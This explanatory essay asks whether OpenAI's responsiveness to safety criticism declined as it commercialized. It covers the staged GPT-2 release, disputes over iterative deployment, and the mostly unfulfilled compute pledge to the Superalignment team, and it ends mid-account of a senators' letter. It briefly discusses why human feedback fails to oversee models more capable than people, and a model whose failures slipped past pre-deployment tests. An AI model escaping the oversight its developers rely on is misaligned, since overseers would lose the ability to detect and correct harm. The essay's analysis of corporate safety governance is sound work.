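# Whether OpenAI's sensitivity to safety criticism declined as it commercialized

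## OpenAI's path from nonprofit to company, and how to judge its response to criticism

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the GPT series of language models and the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations, and by late 2026 it had annualized sales of about $50 billion. Critics, many of them former employees, say the company listens less to safety concerns than it did in its early years. OpenAI responds that it learns about safety by releasing its systems for people to use, and that it corrects itself when something goes wrong.

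The best-known version of the charge comes from Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike left for the rival company Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of letting safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products". Dario and Daniela Amodei, two vice presidents, left in 2020 and also criticized the company afterwards. Dario Amodei later cofounded Anthropic. In *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) recounts these departures while describing the OpenAI Files, a dossier that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled from lawsuits, open letters and press reports. Critics who join a competitor have an interest in faulting OpenAI, but their concerns may well be why they changed jobs.

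In a December 2024 post about its corporate structure, however, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it learned from its first product how much safety in real use differs from what it had expected in the laboratory. On this view, a company learns little about how its systems fail unless it sells products.

Both sides quote OpenAI's wording, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because its references to safety did not decline steadily as revenue rose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in the organization's tax filings and finds that the one for 2024 no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, reads it as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. The remaining sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, was already OpenAI's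 stated mission in March 2019, before it sold anything, although a second clause about building "safe" systems followed it then. AGI is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the filings that Gioino reproduces, the phrase about AI that "safely" benefits humanity first appears for 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

OpenAI's conduct is a better guide to how it responds to criticism. Safety criticism means a public or internal objection that OpenAI's conduct makes harm from its AI systems more likely or harder to detect. Sensitivity to criticism means how readily and how fast the company changes its conduct after such an objection, and how much it gives up to do so.

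### Commercialization from 2015 to 2026

Commercialization here means OpenAI's move from donor-funded research to selling products and raising money from investors who expect a return. OpenAI did neither at first, and its founding announcement described its research as "free from financial obligations" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud division, had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later put the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud providers also gave credits and discounts.

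That was too little for the compute (processing capacity to train, run and study AI models) that the laboratory came to want. Many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk, the biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018. In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore created a "capped-profit" company under its own control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake ($1 billion on $10 million, in TechCrunch's example), and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The new company raised a little over $100 million and then, in July 2019, $1 billion from Microsoft. It estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion.

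OpenAI (2019) wrote that it could do the most good by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. Fifteen months later, in June 2020, it opened a paid programming interface through which outside developers could send text to its GPT-3 models and get text back. OpenAI later acknowledged that, to raise more capital, it had to show that the technology could earn money before AGI arrived. The 2019 statement described what OpenAI believed "today", so the company did not break a commitment, but it did drop a stated plan in little more than a year because it needed capital.

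The interface also complicates the critics' account, because selling access to the model was arguably more cautious than letting people download it. OpenAI (2020) argued that a company can cut off a customer who misuses an interface but cannot take back a model once it is open to download. At first, OpenAI admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. By October 2024 more than 250 million people used it every week, according to Fortune (2024), and investors had put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Gioino reports that this investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company whose investors could own shares with no cap on profits. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside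 its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it and held a stake of about 26 percent, worth some $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

The table shows OpenAI's revenue and valuation. The revenue figures for 2023 to 2025 come from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion*. The 2021 and 2022 figures are estimates by the research firm Sacra and are less reliable.

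| Year | Annualized revenue | Valuation in funding rounds or restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $36 million | |
| 2022 | $200 million | |
| 2023 | $2 billion | |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $157 billion (October) |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | about $500 billion (October) |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (November) | $852 billion (March), $1.25 trillion (November) |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew almost in step with its revenue between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. More compute makes better products possible, and revenue from those products pays for more compute. Safety researchers need the same scarce chips, so they compete with paying customers for them.

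OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, most of it from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June. The company has since postponed the listing until 2027. Altman, the chief executive, told staff that progress on self-improving AI might give the company good reasons to stay private for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and listing now could lower OpenAI's valuation.

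By early November, investors had wired $11 billion of a new round at the $1.25 trillion valuation, with up to $9 billion still to come, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. A month later the round was still open. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays reports that annualized revenue had been flat for two months, at about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, and that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash over the year. A company that is behind its sales targets and preparing to go public has more to lose from a delayed product than OpenAI did as a laboratory in 2019.

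These figures are rough because OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to $40 billion a year, not $50 billion. Growth within the quarter probably explains part of the gap. The method of calculation may explain the rest, since OpenAI adds a projection of customers' future usage to its subscription income, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The imprecision hardly matters for comparing 2019 with 2026.

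### Five questions for each case

Episodes as different as a withheld model and a disputed restructuring become comparable when the same questions apply to all of them.

1. Who criticized OpenAI, and what did they want? The content of the demand matters because a company can grant the easy half of it, for instance by publishing a document when the critics had asked for a delay.
2. What did OpenAI do? An announcement counts for less than an act, and a promise of staff or compute counts only once the staff or compute arrives.
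3. How quickly did it act? The clock starts when the objection reached the company, which for internal warnings can be long before the public heard of it.
4. What did the change cost? The price may be revenue, delay, a lost lead over competitors or an investor's goodwill. Withdrawing a feature that users dislike anyway costs next to nothing.
5. Did the change last, and could outsiders check it?

For the last question, outsiders depend heavily on what OpenAI chooses to publish. A system card is a developer's report of the safety tests it ran on a model and their results. Without one, outsiders have little means of knowing what the developer tested. OpenAI has used the label "frontier model", meaning a model at or near the limit of current capability, to decide which models get a system card. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy for measuring dangerous capabilities, such as skill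 at breaking into computer systems, and for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Because OpenAI wrote this policy and can rewrite it, keeping to it is weaker evidence than keeping to a regulator's rules would be. A revision made just when an old rule would have become expensive to follow deserves particular attention.

Critics can make OpenAI's conduct easier to check by saying in advance what they will look for, which makes it harder for either side to change the criteria later. After the 2025 restructuring, the campaign Not For Private Gain published five indicators to follow over the next year to judge whether OpenAI was using its new structure to serve its charitable mission.

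### Why the answer is hard to establish

Sensitivity to criticism is different from safety. A developer might ignore every critic and still do little harm because its models are weak or its engineers are careful. Another might answer each complaint within days but keep releasing dangerous products, fixing each only after it has hurt someone. Critics can also be wrong, in which case a company is sensible not to change its plans. A finding that OpenAI became less responsive would not by itself show that its products became more dangerous, and the reverse is also true.

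The circumstances in which OpenAI was criticized also changed as it grew. In March 2019 it had around 100 employees and no customers. By the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its critics included former executives, organized watchdogs and a cofounder who was suing it. A company gives way when outside pressure and its own concern about the problem together outweigh what it would lose by giving way. Commercialization raised both the pressure and the potential loss, so OpenAI's concessions could have become rarer or more frequent, depending on which grew faster, even if its willingness to listen stayed constant. Simply counting concessions therefore doesn't show whether its sensitivity declined. A concession is strong evidence of sensitivity if the company gave up a lot to satisfy critics with little power, but weak evidence if it gave up little and the critics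 included prosecutors. A refusal counts most heavily against the company when it would have lost little by agreeing.

A change that follows criticism may have had another cause. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. Former employees and civil-society groups had attacked the plan and Musk had sued over it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54* recounts, and the attorney general of Delaware said she would review the new version. OpenAI may have listened to its critics, but the order of events fits equally well with a fear of losing in court or failing a state review. The same ambiguity arises whenever an accident or a new law comes between the criticism and the change. Critics may still deserve some credit, since their complaints can be what brings a regulator in, but influence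 through a regulator says little about whether OpenAI would have changed on its own. Better evidence would be a change made before any legal threat, or an internal record of why managers decided as they did, though outsiders seldom see such records.

Finally, the famous episodes are a skewed sample. The public mostly sees conflict, because the press does not report objections that a manager accepted informally or warnings that an employee gave up on. The OpenAI Files is skewed further towards conflict, since it was compiled to collect "documented concerns" and drew largely on material that journalists had already published. OpenAI's own posts favour problems it can present as solved. A handful of cases can show how the company behaved under particular pressures, but they cannot show whether its rate of response changed between 2019 and 2026. Outside bodies that grade several AI companies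 on common criteria avoid part of this problem, because their assessments do not depend on scandals and can show whether OpenAI changed differently from its rivals. However, their records start only after ChatGPT, so they do not cover the years before OpenAI had much to sell.

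## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The release of GPT-2 provides the fullest record of how OpenAI handled safety concerns before it had anything to sell. OpenAI announced the language model on 14 February 2019 but did not publish it in full until 5 November. GPT-2 continues a text by predicting one word after another. It was trained on 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Given a prompt about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fluent news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. Results that good usually took several tries, and the model also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

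AI researchers at the time normally put their trained models online so that others could check and build on them. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI instead released only a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, withholding the other three, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could build the same model themselves.

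This caution began inside the company. Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff, identified by pseudonyms, for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share risky work. One senior employee recalled people advising OpenAI in 2018 not to release the model before the American midterm elections. Staff also wanted to set an example, because they thought models would be far more capable within a few years and the field would need to change how it published. They were in a hurry because Google researchers had just described a related model and mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use for it. The employee said that OpenAI had known the decision would be badly received.

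### Four releases in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. In May it added an explicit plan, which it called staged release, to publish progressively larger versions of the model while watching for misuse.

| Month (2019) | Version released | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions could make deceptive or abusive text cheap to produce |
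| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest version, but many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Useful applications, little sign of misuse, lessons from research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version; no strong evidence of misuse; a complete test of the staged plan |

OpenAI's early posts give the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In May the company also began sharing the larger versions privately with selected researchers, and it published a large set of outputs from all four versions so that anyone could study how to detect them.

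The follow-up in August contained the most evidence. OpenAI reported an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples beforehand, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the work of both a human and the model. Of OpenAI's three other partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying use by terrorists, the University of Oregon was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying detection. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

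Software for detecting machine-written text was accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percentage terms, and OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 percent or more. If 1 percent of a million posts came from a machine, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of text would catch 9,500 of those posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag only 990.

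OpenAI acknowledged that findings like Cornell's made it more cautious about releasing language models, yet it published the 774-million-parameter version alongside them. Its main reasons for the release were that people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code and correct grammar, and that nobody seemed to be abusing it.

By November, the Cornell researchers had readers' credibility scores for three sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, but the version it released in August had raised the score by more than three times as much. A developer that compares each version only with the one already public can make every increase look small, even if the total is large. Meanwhile, the Middlebury researchers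 had shown that with some extra training GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI's statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" depends on where its staff looked. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. They also conceded that they could not easily observe skilled groups such as state agencies, and that several governments had experimented with the model. The monitoring is decent evidence that amateurs were not rushing to abuse GPT-2, but it could reveal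 little about anyone working in private.

### What the critics wanted

Most of the criticism in 2019 came from people who thought OpenAI was being too careful. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. They saw nothing special in the model, and no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Shevlane has a good explanation for why they made this accusation so readily. Progress in the field is incremental, so a laboratory that calls its model unusually dangerous also seems to be claiming an unusual breakthrough, and university researchers already felt that company laboratories took more than their share of the credit.

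A more substantive objection was that secrecy hurt defenders. Rowan Zellers led the work on Grover, a similar model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained specifically to write fake news. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence ready when adversaries built their own. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best tools for spotting the text they produce.

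Cohen and a fellow student, Aaron Gokaslan, had published their own copy of the full model that August to show how easily others could make one. Google gave them the computing time, worth $500,000, but Gokaslan thought a frugal team could have done it for less than $10,000. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. The senior employee admitted to him that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the last version.

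Fewer critics complained that OpenAI's restraint was too weak. The closest example is The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, in which the Stanford student Eric Zelikman answered an open letter urging publication. Zelikman supported the February decision but did not want it to be temporary. He would have given the full model only to some nonprofit institutions, under contract and for defined research. He thought a delay of a few months made sense only if lawmakers and researchers would use the time to deal with the consequences, which he doubted. He called for new laws because he did not expect the field to regulate itself, since some organization will eventually do whatever is legal and profitable. By Zelikman's reasoning, OpenAI's release of the full model in November was a mistake.

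Less than three months after the announcement, the May plan gave the first group of critics part of what they wanted by offering a path towards publication and, for a few of them, early access. OpenAI did not release the full model at once, and it chose the partners and approved their projects, so most researchers had to wait for the public versions. It is uncertain whether the criticism caused the change, because OpenAI had called the February decision an experiment and had promised to revisit it.

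OpenAI soon began to describe its staged-release plan as older than it was. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that the company had adopted staged release instead of publishing the full model in February. MIT Technology Review had reported in August that OpenAI revised its stance in May. The February announcement supports the magazine's account, because it did not commit OpenAI to releasing larger versions later.

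OpenAI also won over some of its critics. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the result unless someone changed his mind. By the next day he had spoken to Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who explained how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the control of highly capable AI, then persuaded him that the habit of respecting another developer's caution mattered more than this one model. Leahy's copy proved much weaker than the original. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back their larger models, although AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger.

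### GPT-2 as a baseline

The staged release of GPT-2 is strong evidence that OpenAI was cautious in 2019 but weak evidence that it was sensitive to safety criticism, so it is a poor baseline for measuring a later decline in that sensitivity. The company held back its best model for nine months while much of its own profession mocked it. But it had decided to be careful before anyone criticized it, most of its critics wanted less caution, and it conceded only more openness to them. Hardly any outsiders asked for more caution than OpenAI had already chosen, so nobody can say how the company would have responded if they had.

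The caution also cost OpenAI little money. GPT-2 earned no revenue, and the licence on the published versions let anyone use them and even sell copies, so the delay lost no sales. It did take staff time and long negotiations with partners, and it lost OpenAI goodwill among academics. It also brought OpenAI a great deal of attention. MIT Technology Review wrote that the model had catapulted the laboratory into the public eye. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company a month after the GPT-2 announcement and was looking for investors that year. The publicity may have helped, though that is conjecture. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention behind the release but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

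The GPT-2 release set a high standard for openness to outside checking. OpenAI published findings that counted against its own decisions, let outsiders study the unreleased model and explained its reasoning at each step. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's later conduct with 2019 on disclosure than on willingness to delay, because publishing test results costs a company far less than holding back a product.

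### The 2020 profile

In February 2020, four months before OpenAI opened its first paid service, MIT Technology Review published a profile of the company by Karen Hao, who had spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews. The forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?* quotes her central finding that competitiveness and a growing need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. Many of the current and former employees she interviewed insisted on anonymity, some because they feared retaliation.

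The Nation (2025) reports that OpenAI responded by refusing to speak with Hao for three years, and that its communications team later withdrew an invitation for her to interview employees at its headquarters. OpenAI may still have acted on what she wrote, but its refusal complicates the idea that it took criticism well until it had customers. The year before, its staff had patiently argued with Leahy, an undergraduate who threatened to undo their release plan. His objection, however, was to a single decision that they were keen to explain, while Hao questioned the organization's character and the honesty of its public image. If OpenAI was already changing when she visited, the pressure came from the need to raise money, before it had any sales to protect.

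### The 2025 dispute over how to remember GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI's description of the GPT-2 decision was disputed. The company had published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles built around iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and improving the safeguards for the next one.

The argument starts from OpenAI's view of how AI will progress. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. In that case, developers can learn little from today's models about the dangerous one and can only practice for its arrival. OpenAI now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems. If each is much like the last, developers can use the failures found in one to secure the next. Gradual releases also give society time to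 adapt and let people benefit from the technology sooner.

OpenAI has some evidence that testing misses things. After about two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had most feared. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. Staff paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. But that model was in limited use inside the company, so a developer can discover at least some of what its tests miss before the public is exposed.

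Critics of the document doubted that the steps would be small enough. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He thought some new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected that dangerous abilities may reach the public before anyone has dealt with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepted iterative deployment for current models, provided developers also use it to find out when to stop. He added that it is safer when the developer can still switch the model off, whereas critics in February 2019 had demanded a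 full model that anyone could download.

OpenAI wrote that treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" made sense under its former view that AI would advance in sudden jumps, and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped write the 2019 announcement, called this a rewriting of history. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which made it an early case of iterative deployment, and that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden jumps.

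The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. The announcement gives malicious use and the need for better publication norms as its reasons, not a sudden leap to AGI. His claim that the release was incremental from the start is weaker, since OpenAI did not announce any further steps until May. OpenAI's version is also partly right, because its staff did see GPT-2 as a rehearsal. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field trying to build AGI would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. But a rehearsal is useful even if progress is gradual. The senior employee Shevlane interviewed wanted to change publishing habits early because he expected progress to keep accelerating over several years.

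OpenAI appears to have edited the disputed passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version with "disproportionate" where the page now has "outsized", and without the word "initially" in the statement that OpenAI didn't release the model. Adding "initially" made the passage more accurate, but OpenAI still attributes its caution to a theory it has abandoned. Whether Brundage's complaint prompted the edit is unknown. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

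Brundage cared about the history because he thought the document set up a burden of proof for later decisions, under which people who raise concerns look alarmist and need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company will delay a launch. Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 and was by then at Anthropic, drew a different lesson. In 2024 remarks that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, although he still wanted governments to monitor AI more systematically.

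GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but this does not settle whether the delay was excessive, because nobody knew it in February 2019 and OpenAI gave up very little by waiting to find out. By 2025 a similar delay would have held up a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to regard its caution in 2019 as excessive, whether or not that reason influenced the document.

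## The promise of 20 percent of compute for the Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means making AI much smarter than humans act as people intend. Holding back GPT-2 in 2019 had cost OpenAI little, but this promise would have been expensive to keep, because processors were scarce and ChatGPT was less than a year old. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could even cause human extinction, and that it had no way of controlling such systems. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead a new research team that aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

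The team's plan depended on compute. Developers at the time aligned chatbots mainly by asking people which of several answers they preferred and training the model on their choices. That method fails once people can no longer tell whether the model's work is good. The team therefore wanted to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher, check that they could trust it, and run it at great scale to find ways to align more powerful successors. Leike told Daniel Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that the team could make this system safer even if that made it less capable, because it would never have to compete in the market. The team still needed processors that OpenAI's products also needed.

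OpenAI made the pledge without pressure from critics. "Nobody forced them to," Leike said of his employer in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and he took the promise as a sign that OpenAI was serious. The pledge is therefore evidence of concern about safety, as the GPT-2 decision was, but it isn't evidence either way about sensitivity to criticism. That sensitivity came into question when the team asked for the compute it had been promised.

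### What the team received

OpenAI sets its compute budget every quarter, and researchers can ask for more between budgets. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the regular budget gave the team far less than 20 percent and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the compute shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

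No figure emerged until 2026, when, according to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation found that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Older processors do less work, so a share counted in chips would overstate the computing power the researchers had.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' equity at risk if they criticized the company. Some of the sources may have had a grievance, and the New Yorker may have spoken to the same people. But Kahn's sources agreed on the main point, and OpenAI has never published a figure that contradicts them.

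Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. Besides the remark about "shiny products", he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work in the company.

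Commercial pressure may not have been the only reason for the refusals. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute worsened after this, because the team had lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the trouble had been there from the beginning. If the shortage did begin early, his absence can't explain all of it. OpenAI had also never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so the researchers had no agreed number to hold managers to.

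### What 20 percent could have meant

One of Kahn's sources listed three ways to read the pledge: 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, a pledge of a fifth of that capacity for the whole period would have committed OpenAI to 20 units a year, or 80 in total. A pledge of a fixed quantity to use up over four years would have committed it to 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly.

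Both amounts shrink as a share of OpenAI's total compute, because the pledge covered only compute secured "to date". The table shows how much they shrink under two assumed growth rates, with the total either doubling or tripling every year.

| Year from July 2023 | Total if it doubles yearly | 20 units as a share | 5 units as a share | Total if it triples yearly | 20 units as a share | 5 units as a share |
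|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Tripling is probably the closer estimate, since OpenAI's reported capacity grew slightly more than threefold a year, on average, between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, even on the generous reading, the pledge would commit less than 1 percent of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year.

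The table also assumes that OpenAI could use all 100 units from the start, but Leike told Wiblin that the figure included everything the company had placed purchase orders for. OpenAI explains in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it has to commit to compute years in advance, so some of what it had "secured" in July 2023 may have arrived much later. That is a fair excuse for a slow start, but it doesn't explain why managers refused requests from a team so far below its supposed share.

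It is unclear what total the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent refers to. If it is the compute secured by July 2023, the team received 1 or 2 units in its first year, at most a tenth of what it was due at 20 units a year and less than half of what it was due at 5. Those amounts fit only the back-loaded reading of the promise. If the team kept receiving 1 or 2 units a year, OpenAI would have to supply the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth year.

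If the 1 to 2 percent refers to OpenAI's total compute at the time, the team may have received somewhat more. If that total had already doubled, 1 to 2 percent would be 2 to 4 units, still below 5. If the total had tripled, the range would be 3 to 6 units, and a share above about 1.7 percent would meet the promise when read as 5 units a year. But the team existed for only about ten months, so the total would have had to triple almost immediately.

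There was a reasonable technical case for spending most of the compute late. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at large scale, and the plan needed an automated researcher that nobody had yet built. Delay also suited OpenAI commercially. If its compute tripled every year, the 17 units left for the fourth year would be about 0.6 percent of its compute by then, compared with 17 percent in the first year. The researchers lost more from the delay than that comparison suggests, because they were trying to solve the alignment problem before superintelligence arrived and had set themselves a deadline of mid-2027.

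In 2023 one of Wiblin's listeners pointed to a weakness in the wording, asking whether a fifth of the compute secured so far would end up small beside OpenAI's later spending on making its models more capable. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the increase was much more than threefold. He was also confident that the team would get still more compute if it had a good plan for using it, but his experience over the following months contradicted this.

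The literal wording makes a breach hard to prove, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could still claim that it will supply the compute later in that period. But OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", then refused to give it processors and later closed it. This broke the promise as the team and most outsiders had understood it.

### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's posts within days. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose. According to Kahn, they put much more emphasis on testing models then in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Leike's team existed to prepare for those future models, so Altman and Brockman were in effect defending the priorities he had objected to, though those priorities may be defensible as a research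 strategy.

On 21 May, the day Fortune published Kahn's report, OpenAI (2024) released a safety update for an international summit in Seoul. The update listed ten practices, including testing before release, monitoring for abuse, protecting children and safeguarding elections. OpenAI promised to add time for safety testing before major launches and said that its investment in safety would "only increase over time". The update did not mention the 20 percent pledge. OpenAI had probably prepared it for the summit rather than in response to Fortune, but it came out four days after Leike's resignation, and OpenAI could easily have used it to say that the pledge still stood.

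A week later the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and recommend changes. Its members were the directors Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, along with five of OpenAI's technical and policy experts (OpenAI, 2024). The committee reviewed decisions and did no research, so it could not replace the Superalignment team even if it worked perfectly. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, was therefore misleading in writing that Altman would lead a new team with the same charge as the one he had dismantled. Altman's membership was a separate problem, because the chief executive would help judge his own company's decisions.

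OpenAI corrected that in September. After the 90-day review, it made the committee an independent body of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave the committee, alongside the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This was a real concession because people who did not run the company could now delay its products. It also lasted, since the nonprofit kept the committee after the 2025 restructuring, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges. But the committee recommendations that OpenAI described covered governance, security, transparency, outside collaboration and safety frameworks, and did not include any allocation of compute.

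The only direct answer about the pledge came after five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to put 20 percent of its computing resources into AI safety research. If so, what steps was it taking, and if not, what percentage was it devoting instead (US Senate, 2024)?

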